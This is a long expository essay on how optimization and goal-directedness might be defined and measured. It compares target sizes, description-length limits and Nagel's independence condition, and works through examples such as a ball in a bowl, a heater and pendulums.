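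She also noticed that changing the target can change what counts as a perturbation. For a satellite with thrusters that hold it in orbit, drag is a perturbation and the thrusters are part of the system, but these roles swap if the target is scrap on the ground. She argued that on a billiard table with no friction and perfectly elastic collisions, every ball would eventually drop into a pocket, so the target is "all balls in pockets" and friction is only a perturbation. Flint's definition refers to a tendency, and she took this to mean that a system can tend towards a target it never reaches. That reading is too generous, because an analyst could then blame any miss on perturbations.

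### The bottle cap with a larger basin

The capped bottle failed Flint's definition because he took both its basin and its target to be "all the water inside". The same researcher objected that he didn't have to choose that basin. She imagined a bottle in a sealed room, with a cap that lets water molecules in but not out. If the basin includes water anywhere in the room, all of it ends up in the bottle, so the bottle is an optimizing system. The same bottle and cap would fail the definition with Flint's narrower basin.

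The analyst can solve this problem by always using the full basin, because once the target is fixed, the way the system moves determines which states lead to it. For the one-way cap, the full basin is the whole room. For an ordinary cap, it is "all the water inside", because molecules outside never get in, so the bottle fails the definition whichever basin the analyst would prefer. The rule also answers the worry in *Defining optimization* that putting on a cap greatly reduces the states open to the water, although nobody would call a cap an optimizer. Under the rule, an ordinary cap doesn't qualify because it stops water from leaving but doesn't bring any back.

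An analyst who uses the full basin can still choose the target and the configuration space, and can manufacture any score by choosing the configuration space alone.

### Dummy variables

Another commenter on Flint's essay described how to do it. Let a rule f carry each state x to the next, with basin B and target T. Add n binary variables, written together as d, and let the rule reset them all to zero at every step:

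(x, d) → (f(x), 0).

The new basin contains each state of B paired with every setting of the dummy variables, so it is 2ⁿ times as large as B. The new target contains each state of T paired only with zeros, so it is the same size as T. The score rises by n bits, while the original variable behaves as before.

Adding ten dummy variables raises the score for the ball in a single bowl from 5.64 to 15.64 bits. It also raises the score for the merged target at A = 4.9, which had covered the whole space, from 0 to 10 bits. That target now requires only that the dummy variables be zero and lets the ball be anywhere, so a ball glued in place would also score 10 bits.

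Banning fictitious variables wouldn't solve this, since real systems contain variables that behave the same way. The commenter's milder example was a program that repeatedly sets a variable to 0. It scores 8 bits if the variable occupies 8 bits of memory and 64 if it occupies 64, although the task is no harder. A program that clears a megabyte of working memory on every cycle would gain 8 million bits. Flint can't easily exclude that memory, because he insists that a program's configuration is the physical state of the whole computer.

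The commenter suggested choosing the configuration space by Occam's razor, but expected the result to depend on the observer's prior beliefs. Ideally, two observers who model a system differently would agree on its score to within a constant, but the commenter suspected that this could not be guaranteed.

### Lengths, energies and expectations

Even when analysts agree on the variables, the score depends on how they measure size, because the configurations in a continuous space cannot be counted. *Defining optimization*, from the research group Dovetail, therefore refers to bits of optimization only where the state space has a probability measure, which assigns each set of states a share of the total probability.

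The figures for the ball give equal lengths of x equal weight. If the analyst records x³ instead, positions run from −125 to 125 and "within 0.1 of position 0" becomes "within 0.001 of 0". The target's share falls from 2% to 0.0008%, and its score triples to 16.9 bits. Recording any odd power of x multiplies the score by that power. With x⁵, the merged target for A = 2 scores 6.26 bits, more than the unmerged target originally scored.

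Ordinary physical quantities create the same problem. The target "slower than 1% of top speed" scores 6.64 bits if equal ranges of speed count equally, but 13.29 bits if equal ranges of kinetic energy do, because energy grows with the square of speed. Only the whole space is immune to such changes, because its share is 100% under every measure, and adding dummy variables removes that exception.

One way to choose a measure is to ask how likely the system would be to land in the target if nothing special were going on. Alex Altair does this in an unfinished essay, *Draft: Introduction to optimization*. He imagines probes landing on a fog-covered planet and rolling together at the bottom of a crater. Someone who expected them to stay roughly where they landed would be surprised and assign the crater many bits, while someone who knew about the crater would expect this result and assign it few.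 For a rocket that carries samples back to Earth, Altair considers uniform distributions over three sets: all the space around both planets, every outcome that releases the same energy, and every orbit with that energy that passes through the launch site. These give different scores, and he concludes that there is not always an objective choice.

The measure fails when an observer knows the mechanism and can calculate its effects, because that observer already expects E(θ) and every system, including the heater, scores 0. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* complained that nothing would be an optimizer to someone who knew everything. The reply was that Yudkowsky's measure is meant to capture surprise relative to the belief that no optimizer is present. That answers the complaint only if we can say what would happen without an optimizer, and another commenter called finding this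 default distribution the entire problem. For instance, a taco is easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert, but a theory has to explain where that judgement comes from.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries a score that takes account of how good each outcome is, but the score still depends on which outcomes are listed. Adding a disastrous outcome changes it, even if that outcome has no chance of happening. *Preliminary Thoughts on Quantifying Optimisation* accepts that a system has no score on its own. Its measure is always relative to a configuration space, the sets of configurations that count as events, a probability measure, and the functions that the process is supposed to minimize.

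### A metal bar and the entropy of the universe

Physics seems to offer a neutral way to measure size, which is to count microstates, the detailed arrangements of particles. The question of measurement came up when a commenter noted that heat spreads through a metal bar until its temperature is uniform, from almost any starting distribution that doesn't vaporize it. Uniform temperature is a single condition, and the basin of starting distributions that lead to it is vast, so the bar looks like an excellent optimizing system.

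Flint answers a similar example, a hot rock cooling in air, by arguing that the target is not small, because most ways of distributing energy among the particles leave the rock and the air at about the same temperature. He applies the same reasoning to the universe, which tends towards maximum entropy, the condition that the largest number of microstates share. Nearly every possible arrangement is already close to that condition, so he calls the universe at best an extremely weak optimizing system.

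A target's score can depend heavily on what the analyst counts. Suppose a box of gas holds a million molecules, each in the left or right half, and the target is "between 495,000 and 505,000 on the left". If the analyst counts the possible numbers of molecules on the left, the target covers 1% of them and scores 6.64 bits. If the analyst counts arrangements of individual molecules, the target contains all but about one in 10²² of them and scores almost zero. The commenter who raised the metal bar preferred the first count, arguing that people care about large-scale conditions, and concluded that the universe is an extremely powerful optimizer that takes almost forever to finish.

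Flint wants to admit the ball and exclude the bar, but his count of microstates excludes both. Another commenter observed that a given amount of energy can keep a ball moving in only a few ways but can warm the ball and its surroundings in a vast number of ways. A ball at rest at the bottom of a hill is therefore the typical case, just like a bar at uniform temperature. Counting large-scale conditions instead admits both.

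The trouble is worse than a few awkward examples. In classical mechanics, a closed system preserves volume in the space of positions and momenta, a result known as Liouville's theorem. Let φ_t(B) be the set of states that the basin B has turned into after time t. If all of them lie in the target T, then

vol(B) = vol(φ_t(B)) ≤ vol(T).

The target can't be smaller than the basin. The earlier argument relied only on two complete states never merging, but a set of states also can't shrink. Flint asks for closed physical systems described in full, and by this measure no such system could satisfy his definition. The bottle with the one-way cap couldn't exist as a closed system for the same reason. *Defining optimization* similarly concludes that optimization can only be temporary in ergodic systems, whose paths eventually spread through the whole state space.

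Flint's own example of a tree has the same problem. His definition compares the target with the basin, which contains only states with a viable seed or tree, but he calls the target tiny because most arrangements of the same atoms are a shapeless gas. A commenter illustrated the problem with a mushroom that grows from spores in a sealed box. Since entropy rises, there must be more ways to arrange the atoms after it has grown than before.

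The Johns Hopkins researcher would drop the size limit. In her view, a system that gets nearly everything into its target is a strong optimizer, and it only needs to move from a larger set to a smaller one. The universe would then count as an optimizing system, but so would a system with almost any merged target, as long as the target left out a few configurations.

### Stray cells in the Game of Life

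In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar move the question to a discrete setting where every rule is known, John Conway's infinite grid of live and dead cells. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. They place a pattern in a range of contexts, meaning different surroundings on the board, and call it robust for a property if the board eventually has that property in every context. A property is a set of boards, so it serves as the target set.

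They also define a pattern's minimal property, the smallest property for which it is robust across a given set of contexts. This is the same as the merged target. One example is an eater, a pattern that can absorb small travelling patterns called gliders and recover its shape. If the contexts contain only gliders heading for the eater, its minimal property is a single board containing only the eater. A pattern that never changes, surrounded by other patterns that never change, gives a different final board in each context, so its minimal property grows as fast as the set of contexts. The heater and the unheated room differ in the same way.

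"Smallest" again needs a measure. Krakovna and Kumar consider counting the boards, averaging the number of live cells or the area they occupy, and using the complexity of the property's description. They leave the choice open because none of these seems clearly correct. Their definition of robustness also does not exclude trivial targets by itself. If a property already holds on every starting board, the pattern achieves it at once, and its basin is the set of all contexts.

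Krakovna and Kumar then discovered the dummy variables by accident. They had first counted the empty board as an optimizing system, because a few stray live cells on it soon die out. They withdrew the example when they realized that stray cells also die out in the empty areas around any finite pattern, which would make every finite pattern an optimizing system.

They compare a block, a square of four live cells that stays as it is, to the bottle cap and don't count it as an optimizing system. If n sites well away from the block and three cells apart in each direction can each be alive or dead, there are 2ⁿ possible boards. A live site has no live neighbours, so it dies at the next step, and no dead cell touches enough live sites to come to life. All 2ⁿ boards therefore turn into the block alone, giving a score of n bits. The grid is infinite, so there is no limit to n.

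A commenter proposed dividing such a board into systems that don't affect each other. The commenter's example was two planets 20 light years away that may be about to collide whatever people do on Earth. The universe as a whole would reliably reach a state in which they have collided, but the two regions have no contact in the meantime, so one can analyse them separately. Dividing the board this way would remove the stray cells, but the same method would not remove dummy variables that have some small influence. In Flint's square-root program, each dummy variable could shift the estimate by a millionth before resetting. The program would correct the shift and every starting state would still lead to 1.414, but the extra bits would remain.

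### What an observer finds natural

One commenter told Flint that an analyst can always call a system's final states its target, so the definition must rely on the target being compact or natural in some way. Flint answered that most systems, when pushed, go off in a different direction and don't return to any small set. The commenter replied that this works only if "small" has a definite meaning, because otherwise the target could be all the directions in which the system might go.

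Altair acknowledges the same weakness in a comment on his *draft introduction to optimization*, noting that one can take the path a system followed and declare it the ordering the system was climbing. *Defining optimization* doesn't treat such trivial targets as a serious threat, but says a good definition should deal with them. Flint considered requiring a compact description when he discussed such orderings, but found the idea "quite dicey".

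Another commenter argued that whether a system counts as optimizing depends mainly on whether an observer sees the target states as a natural class. What seems natural depends on what the observer has seen before. This effect reinforces itself, because people build systems around categories they find natural, and those systems make the categories familiar to others. Someone who grew up with thermostats will readily see "a room at 20°C" as one kind of thing, although it covers a vast number of arrangements of air molecules that have little else in common.

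## Limiting the length of the target's description

Observers who disagree about which targets are natural might still agree about which take longer to describe. "A room at 20°C" is a short phrase, while a list of unrelated arrangements of air molecules would fill a library. Another way to limit admissible targets, then, is to accept only those with short descriptions.

### Orderings that fit every system

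The idea came up when a commenter asked Flint to replace the target set with a utility function, which ranks states by giving each one a number. The commenter imagined trying to travel as fast as possible. No set of states can serve as the target, because at any speed the traveller will try to go faster. An ordering of states handles this case because it can rank faster states above slower ones without specifying where the traveller should end up.

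Flint replied that using an ordering makes robustness hard to define. If a system is robust whenever it keeps climbing the ordering after a push, every system is an optimizing system, because someone can always find an ordering that it climbs. He considered accepting only orderings with a compact representation, or only those more compact than competing explanations of the same behaviour, but called this "quite dicey".

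Later in the exchange he mentioned an ordering that shows why, which ranks states by entropy. It can be described in one word, and thermodynamics implies that every closed system moves up that ranking. Flint replied, as he had about the hot rock and the universe, that almost all states rank about equally, and he asked whether anyone knew a good measure of how tightly an ordering constrains a system. He had to return to measuring size to deal with an ordering that has a short description but fits every closed system.

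### Goals as compressed behaviour

The standard measure of an object x's description length is its Kolmogorov complexity K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. A short program that outputs an object proves that the object is simple, but there is no general method for proving that a shorter program doesn't exist.

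Michele Campolo applies this measure to goals in *Goals and short descriptions*. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each observation. It can be written as a lookup table with an entry for every observation, but most such tables can't be compressed. Some policies, though, come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. In a maze, the reward might be 1 at the exit and slightly negative everywhere else. The learning algorithm and a short procedure that finds the exit on a map of the maze then determine the whole policy. The same procedure works in a larger maze, while the table needs a new entry for every added square. On this view, saying that an agent's goal is to leave mazes compresses its behaviour across many mazes into a few words.

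A commenter objected that a policy of always choosing action A is also very short, yet nobody would say it has a goal. Campolo agreed, because such an agent does nothing to ensure that it can still perform A when conditions make that difficult. The jammed heater is an agent of this kind, since "supply 7.5 degrees per hour" describes everything it does in any weather.

In the maze example, Campolo's procedure reads the map and returns a target, so the target is "the exit of whatever maze this is". This has the same form as "the lowest point of whatever bowl this is" in the bowl example.

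### Counting bits for the bowl

Naming one endpoint of the ball to within 0.1 takes 5.64 bits, the same number that a target of that width scored for its size. An analyst who wants the ball to pass in m different bowls could list the endpoint for each bowl in turn, and if the endpoints follow no pattern, the list takes

5.64m bits.

The description "the lowest point" has the same length no matter how many bowls there are. Its exact length depends on the programming language, but suppose it takes 50 bits and "wherever the ball stops" takes 80.

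| Target | 1 bowl | 10 bowls | 100 bowls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.1 of position 0 | 5.6 bits | 5.6 bits | 5.6 bits |
| A list of endpoints | 5.6 bits | 56 bits | 564 bits |
| The lowest point | 50 bits | 50 bits | 50 bits |
| Wherever the ball stops | 80 bits | 80 bits | 80 bits |

A limit of 100 bits excludes the list once there are 18 bowls, but it never excludes "the lowest point", the redescription that caused the original problem. The limit even favours that redescription, because the more bowls the analyst tries, the better the rule looks compared with the list.

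Strictly speaking, the limit doesn't exclude the list either. For these m bowls, the list and the rule pick out exactly the same positions, and Kolmogorov complexity is a property of the object described, not of the wording. If the program may read the shapes of the bowls, the shortest program for the list is the rule. So the limit excludes only a long wording of the target.

The last row is worse because it doesn't depend on bowls. A short program can take any law of motion and any starting state, run the law forward and report where the system stops. The same program works for every system, so the choice T(θ) = E(θ) has a fixed length for the ball, the unheated room and the jammed heater. The billiard balls also need the starting state, which the program already takes as input. A length limit also doesn't restrict dummy variables, since "and all million of them are zero" is a short phrase.

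Weighing a description's length against the target's precision still does not rule out "wherever the ball stops". Suppose a target scores 5.64 bits for each bowl in which it picks out a fiftieth of the space, minus the length of its description. The list then scores zero, because its precision and its length are both 5.64m bits, and that is a fair score for a target someone copied from the results. The whole configuration space scores close to zero, because it has no precision and a very short description. But "the lowest point" scores 5.64m − 50 and "wherever the ball stops" scores 5.64m − 80, and both scores grow without limit as the analyst adds bowls.

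### Why the empty description is among the shortest

The same difficulty appears in attempts to infer what people want from their behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) splits a person's behaviour into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which represents how the person turns wants into actions, including any irrationality. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

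Many pairs are compatible with any policy, and the question is whether a preference for short descriptions picks out a sensible one. Consider a greedy planner p_g, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and a reward function R_π that gives 1 for whatever π does and 0 for anything else. This pair is compatible with π, but it is "wherever it stops" in another form. It is also about as short as a compatible pair can be. Given any compatible pair, a program can recover π by applying p to R, and can then build the greedy pair from π with a few more instructions. So, in any language where those instructions are short,

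K(p_g, R_π) ≤ K(p, R) + c

for every compatible pair (p, R), where c is a small constant that covers the extra instructions.

Armstrong and Mindermann add that reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and the length of the description nearly unchanged. In the bowl example, the ball can be described as seeking low ground or as seeking high ground but always moving the wrong way, and the two descriptions have about the same length.

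They also argue, without claiming a proof, that the sensible pairs are long. A description of someone's biases would have to record, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If they are right, a tight length limit would reject accurate accounts of human goals and keep the empty ones. The builders in Flint's essay face a similar problem. If their target is a house that matches the architect's drawings, its description has to include the drawings, and any limit that allows this would also allow the much shorter description "wherever it stops".

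### Weighing effort against triviality

Adam Shimi has a different aim in *Focus*, which is to measure how far a system is trying to reach a goal, separately from how often it succeeds. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, consistently loses to its successor AlphaZero but is still trying to win.

Shimi takes a goal to be a set of states G and gives a reward of 1 inside G and 0 outside it. He considers all the policies that reinforcement learning could produce from this reward, including half-trained ones. A system is highly focused on G if its policy is close to one of these. He notes that this set of policies must exclude some, because if training may start from any policy and stop at once, it can produce every policy, and every system is then fully focused on every goal.

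Even with that problem fixed, every system has maximum focus on the goal that contains all states, because no policy can miss it. Shimi proposes weighing focus against the triviality of the goal, so that slight focus on a demanding goal can count for more than total focus on a trivial one. By triviality he means the size of the set, and in the comments he defends a weight inversely proportional to size. His proposal often resembles a limit on description length, but the two can disagree, since the goal "any state at all" has a very short description and is also the most trivial goal possible.

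Like any limit on size, this weight handles large merged targets but has no effect on "the lowest point".

One commenter objected to goals of the form "A or B", because a system that only ever fetches bananas would count as fully focused on "fetch me bananas or beat me at chess". The commenter suggested defining a goal as a function from environments to sets of states, and scoring the system by its worst environment. The banana-fetcher would then fail in an environment with no bananas and a chess position one move from checkmate. This is an improvement for merged goals, and Shimi liked it. But this discussion has been writing such a function as T(θ), and the suggestion doesn't prevent someone from choosing T(θ) = E(θ). That goal is tiny in every environment, and the system does equally well in all of them.

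### Kosoy's measure

Vanessa Kosoy sets no absolute limit on a goal's length. She compares it with the length of the behaviour that the goal is supposed to explain. Let π be a policy, U a utility function and ζ a prior, meaning the probabilities that the agent assigns to different environments before it has seen anything. Kosoy says that π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are some U and ζ such that every policy π′ that expects at least as much utility as π satisfies

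K(π′) ≥ D(ζ₀‖ζ) + K(U) + g.

Here ζ₀ is the Solomonoff prior, which gives more weight to environments that shorter programs can generate, and D(ζ₀‖ζ) measures in bits how far ζ departs from it. This term stops an analyst from hiding the behaviour in contrived beliefs, such as the belief that any other course of action leads to disaster. In words, π scores g if matching its performance takes at least g more bits than stating the goal and the beliefs.

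Since π matches its own performance, it is one of the policies π′, and so

g ≤ K(π) − K(U) − D(ζ₀‖ζ).

Suppose someone makes up a utility function U that rewards only following π. Kosoy's definition allows this, but U has to contain a description of π, so K(U) is about as large as K(π) and g is about zero. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy acknowledges that such a utility function exists for any policy, but rejects Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that behaviour alone therefore can't reveal a utility function.

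Her first attempt had a gap. "The best policy for U and ζ" describes a policy and is only slightly longer than U and ζ together, so it seemed that no policy could score more than a small constant. Her first remedy was to count computation as well as length. The total then includes the size of the circuit that runs the policy, the memory it uses, and the time and memory needed to prepare it. She takes logarithms of the times, so that a brute-force search through all strings of n bits adds about as much to the total as writing n bits into the program.

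A commenter on Campolo's post imagined a chess program with a 100-byte test for checkmate, 50,000 bytes of training code and a trained network of a billion bytes. The finished player's Kolmogorov complexity is at most about 50,000 bytes, because a program that spends a year training the network and then runs it counts as a description of the player. A measure has to count the year of training to reflect how much harder it is to play well than to recognize a win.

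Kosoy later found that the version without these penalties also works. With an uncomputable prior such as the Solomonoff prior, no program can carry out the instruction "find the best policy", so that short description can't be used.

If the ball's law of motion is its policy, g is close to zero for the ball in the bowl, as Flint's critics wanted, because "move downhill" is about as long as "the lowest point". But the score is low because the policy is short, not because the target moves with the bowl, as the heater shows. Its control law, du/dt = c(20 − T), is also very short, and g can't exceed K(π), so the heater scores close to zero too, although it reaches a fixed target in any weather. Kosoy set out to measure intelligence, and a heater has very little of it. But a test meant to separate the heater from the unheated room can't use a score that is nearly zero for both.

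### Charging for a look at the mechanism

"The lowest point" is a short description only because the bowl supplies the missing information. An obvious fix is to count that information too, by defining a target's description length as the length of the rule plus the number of bits the rule has to read from the mechanism.

To find the lowest point to within 0.1, the rule needs up to 5.64 bits from each bowl. For m bowls with patternless endpoints, using the rule takes about 50 + 5.64m bits, which is more than the list takes. "Wherever the ball stops" loses its advantage in the same way, but the heater keeps its advantage. With the earlier range of weather and a tolerance of 2 degrees, specifying a temperature takes 3.46 bits. The heater's analyst does this once, but the unheated room's analyst has to do it every day because the target depends on the weather. Over 30 days of patternless weather,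 this takes 104 bits, not counting the rule itself.

So the penalty for bits read separates the heater from the room, which a plain length limit can't do. But it also penalizes any system whose target is supposed to change. If the owner of a thermostat picks a new temperature at random each morning, "the temperature on the dial" gets the same daily penalty as "the temperature outdoors". The same problem affects Campolo's maze agent. Finding the exit in a maze of 100 squares means reading 6.64 bits from the map, and these are counted again for every new maze, so the short goal that was supposed to work in all mazes saves no bits over a list of exits.

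The penalty for a longer description also depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose that an analyst records how much warmer the room is than the air outside. The unheated room's target is then "a difference of 0", while the heater's target is "a difference of 20 minus the outdoor temperature", which changes with the weather. This choice reverses which room has the longer description, although both rooms behave as before. To prevent this, the analyst must decide beforehand which variables count as independent of the mechanism, and that decision accomplishes most of what the penalty was meant to accomplish.

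### Which language

All these lengths assume a programming language, and a different language gives different lengths. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For any two general-purpose languages L and M, there is a constant c such that

|K_L(x) − K_M(x)| ≤ c for every object x.

A programmer can write an interpreter in L that runs programs written in M. Any description in M then works in L with the interpreter added in front, and the interpreter's length doesn't depend on x.

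The theorem supports comparisons between descriptions whose lengths grow at different rates. A list of patternless endpoints gets longer by 5.64 bits per bowl, so in any language it is longer than "the lowest point" once there are enough bowls. Campolo relies on this kind of growth, and can reasonably say that the choice of language doesn't change the core of the analysis.

A limit of 100 bits gets no such support because the constant can be arbitrarily large, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out. Their example is a language in which the string "0" stands for one favoured pair of planner and reward, and every other pair has an extremely long description. An analyst could similarly invent a language with a one-bit name for the list of 100 endpoints. The list takes 564 bits in an ordinary language, so the constant between the two languages is at least 563, which the theorem allows. The analyst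 could evade the penalty for reading the mechanism just as easily, by giving the language a basic word for positions measured from the bottom of the bowl.

Armstrong and Mindermann require a reasonable language by demanding that a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward, have short programs. They leave "short" to intuition and describe the general question of what makes a language reasonable as a long-standing open problem.

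Kosoy's measure also shifts by no more than a constant when the language changes. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* contrasts it with an earlier measure of intelligence by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which has no comparable guarantee. Such a shift can still reverse the order of two policies that score 20 and 30. Only an infinite score, which Kosoy calls perfect goal-directedness, stays the same under every change of language. In the version of the measure that doesn't penalize computation, only an uncomputable policy can reach that score.

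## Requiring independent variables: Nagel's condition and its counterexamples

Decades before Flint discussed the ball in the bowl, philosophers of biology tried to exclude it by restricting the system itself, rather than the target's size or the length of its description. They wanted an account of goals that would cover kidneys, woodpeckers and guided missiles without appealing to intentions or future causes, but a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl kept satisfying it. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Mark Bedau calls the search for a condition that excludes such systems the equilibrium problem.

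### Plasticity and persistence

The account grew out of cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. As Lee and McShea recount in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness* (2020), Gerd Sommerhoff argued in 1950 that a goal-directed system must adjust its behaviour to its target, and in 1953 Richard Braithwaite proposed plasticity, movement towards the goal under varied circumstances. Ernest Nagel built persistence and plasticity into the version that later writers mostly discuss.

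Tugby's *The property of goal-directedness* (2024) defines plasticity and persistence relative to a named outcome. A system is plastic if it achieves the outcome from different starting positions or by different causal routes. It is persistent if it responds to disturbances, within some range, with compensating changes that keep it on course. A disturbance is anything that would have prevented the outcome if the system had not compensated.

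The marble has both properties. It reaches 0, the lowest point of the honey-filled bowl, from anywhere between −5 and 5. If someone pushes it from 1 to 4, its speed of return also rises from 1 to 4, so the correction grows with the disturbance.

For a system like this, persistence adds almost nothing to plasticity because, as Kosoy noted of Flint's definition, a marble pushed to 4 behaves just like one released at 4. Lee and McShea make a similar point in measuring the two properties. They measure persistence by how much more likely than chance an entity is to move towards its goal after a perturbation, which they say amounts to its tendency to move towards the goal from any point. They measure plasticity by how much the entity's path lengthens as it starts further away, compared with an entity that goes straight there. The marble in honey always moves towards 0 and never takes a detour,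 so it would get the best possible score on both. Lee and McShea don't propose using these scores to decide which systems have goals.

Both definitions take the outcome as given, so whether the marble is persistent depends on what the ambiguous phrase "the bottom of the bowl" means. If it means the lowest point, then reshaping the bowl is a disturbance, rolling to the new lowest point is the compensating change, and the marble is persistent. If it means position 0, the marble isn't persistent, because it rolls away from that position when the lowest point moves.

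Bedau contrasts the marble with an example Nagel took from physiology. The water content of a mammal's blood stays near 90%. When the animal drinks, its kidneys remove more water and its muscles release less into the blood. When it sweats, both rates change the other way. Like the marble, this system is plastic and persistent, and its outcome is a number.

Nagel refused to count the marble as goal-directed, even to a low degree, because nearly every process that restores an equilibrium would then qualify and the term would no longer distinguish anything. Bedau adds that the definition would give a faulty system the wrong goal. If a diseased kidney held the blood at 80% water, the system would be plastic and persistent with respect to 80%, so the definition would make 80% its goal. The choice T(θ) = E(θ) makes malfunction impossible in the same way.

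### Nagel's added condition

Nagel's remedy was to require the variables governing the system to be independent, or "orthogonal". Within certain limits, the value of one variable must be compatible with any simultaneous values of the others. If two variables u and v can range over sets U and V, every pair in U × V must be possible. If a law of nature confines the pairs to a single curve, the variables are not independent.

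Nagel's example was the Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine. The engine spins a pair of weighted arms, which swing outwards as the speed rises and close the steam valve, so the engine slows down. The speed of the engine and the spread of the arms go together when the governor is connected, but only because of how the machine was built. No known law of nature links them, so any speed is compatible with any spread when the governor is disconnected.

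In the bowl, by contrast, the laws of motion link the marble's displacement to the force that returns it. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) calls the requirement "somewhat obscure" but says its purpose is clearly to exclude processes that result from simple physical law.

Under this condition, whether a system counts as goal-directed depends on what scientists know. Patrick Suppes reports in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited* (2012) that Nagel accepted this dependence on known laws as an honest admission about the state of science. In 1961 Nagel had already pointed out that physicists before Newton regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, and that people stop regarding systems this way as they come to understand their mechanisms. He left open whether the distinction between goal-directed and other systems always has an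 objective basis.

### Six readings and their counterexamples

Nagel's wording doesn't specify which variables must be independent. Bedau considers six conditions that a defender might propose, some from Nagel and some from later authors. A successful condition would include the kidneys and muscles and exclude everything else in this table.

| Condition | Marble in bowl | Rubber pendulum | Magnetic pendulum | Kidneys and muscles |
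|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent variables | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Two independent restoring forces | no | no | yes | yes |
| Two restoring forces that are also coordinated | no | no | no | no |
| Deflecting forces independent of restoring forces | no | no | no | no |
| The same, apart from the balance the system itself creates | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| No simple, direct link from deflecting to restoring forces | no | unclear | unclear | yes |

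Bedau challenges the demand for two independent variables by imagining a pendulum that hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. Temperature and gravity both affect the swing, and neither determines the other. He also imagines a pendulum that hangs from a balloon, so that gravity weakens slightly as the balloon rises. Neither pendulum seems any more goal-directed than an ordinary one, and most real pendulums have an extra influence like these. These counterexamples succeed. Bedau even concedes more than he needs to by saying that the condition excludes the plain marble. Without the honey, a marble can have any speed at any position, so its position and speed are two independent variables.

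A defender may reply that temperature does nothing to bring the bob back, and so require two independent restoring forces. Bedau answers with a pendulum that has a steel bob and a magnet beneath it. Gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back, but adding the magnet does not give the pendulum a goal.

The mathematics supports him. In honey, and for small swings, the bob's sideways position x obeys

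dx/dt = −gx − mx,

where g and m are the strengths of the two pulls. If w is the percentage of water in the blood, and p and q are the strengths with which the kidneys and muscles respond, then in the simplest model

dw/dt = −p(w − 90) − q(w − 90).

The equations for the pendulum and the organs are the same except for the letters. A strict reader of Nagel might object that the two pulls on the bob aren't independent at a given moment, since both depend on x. But both organs depend on w in the same way, so either both systems meet the condition or neither does. The condition also excludes Nagel's own best example, because a Watt governor has only one restoring variable, the flow of steam.

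A further requirement that the restoring forces be coordinated would exclude the magnetic pendulum, but it would also exclude the kidneys and muscles. In Bedau's description, each organ responds directly only to the water in the blood, so the organs are no more coordinated than gravity and magnetism are. This objection depends on a simplified physiology. Hormones link many organs in a real body, and a defender of the requirement could look for coordination there. The governor and a room with a single heater would still fail the requirement, since neither has two forces to coordinate.

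The fourth condition instead requires whatever deflects the system to be independent of whatever restores it. This excludes all the pendulums, but it also excludes anything persistent, because persistence means that the restoring force matches the deflecting one. For example, once a heater with integral control has settled the room at 20°C, the heat supply is k(20 − T_out), so the weather determines it exactly. Bedau's objection is decisive here, and Nagel accepted it when Andrew Woodfield raised it in 1976.

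Nagel therefore revised the condition to set aside any balance that the system itself produces. The governor's variables match only because someone connected them, so they count as independent. Bedau replies that the same is true of a marble in a bowl. If someone shatters the bowl or slices off its sides, the marble no longer rolls back, so the balance between deflecting and restoring forces also came from the system's structure.

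This counterexample is weaker than the earlier ones. Disconnecting the governor leaves two working variables that can take any combination of values, whereas shattering the bowl removes the restoring force. But we can separate the marble's variables without removing the force by letting the bowl's lowest point a vary. The marble's pull is a − x, where x is its position. With the marble at 3, moving a between −5 and 5 gives any pull from −8 to 2. Position and pull can then take any combination within limits, and only the choice of a particular bowl ties them together, much as the linkage ties the arms to the engine. So Bedau's conclusion still holds if we vary a instead of shattering the bowl.

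The last condition, which Bedau takes from Robert Van Gulick, requires that the link between deflecting and restoring forces not be "simple and direct". Bedau responds with a more elaborate pendulum. Its steel bob hangs by a rubber band from a balloon, above an electromagnet, and the whole pendulum hangs from the bob of another pendulum. The apparatus is in a chamber without gravity, and a generator at a distant waterfall powers the magnet. The number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge controls the temperature, and so the length of the rubber band. The causes are now remote and complicated, but the pendulum still doesn't seem to have a goal.

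This is his least convincing case. The waterfall and the bridge complicate the background, but if someone pushes the bob, the magnet's pull on it changes at once. Making that link indirect would require a camera to track the bob and a computer to drive a motor that pushes it back. Many people would call that a controller with a goal, so the example would no longer be convincing.

Another weakness of the condition is that it can classify two systems differently even when they end up in the same state. Suppose a computer reads an outdoor thermometer and runs a heater and a cooler to keep a room at the outside temperature. In any weather, the room settles at the same temperature as an unheated room would. The condition admits the controlled room and excludes the unheated one because their mechanisms differ, and it doesn't help the analyst choose which target to name for either.

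Okasha concludes that attempts to make this approach work have arguably failed. No version excludes the marble, picks out a unique goal, and also allows for goals that a system never reaches. He attributes this to the fact that many goals fit the same behaviour.

### What independence asks of the target

The revised condition gives different answers depending on where the analyst measures deflection from. If the analyst measures from position 0, the marble's deflection is x and its pull is a − x, and the two can take any combination of values as the bowl's lowest point, a, varies. If the analyst measures from the lowest point, the deflection is x − a and the pull is its negative, so a deflection of 3 always gives a pull of −3. A steeper bowl would change the size of the pull but not its direction.

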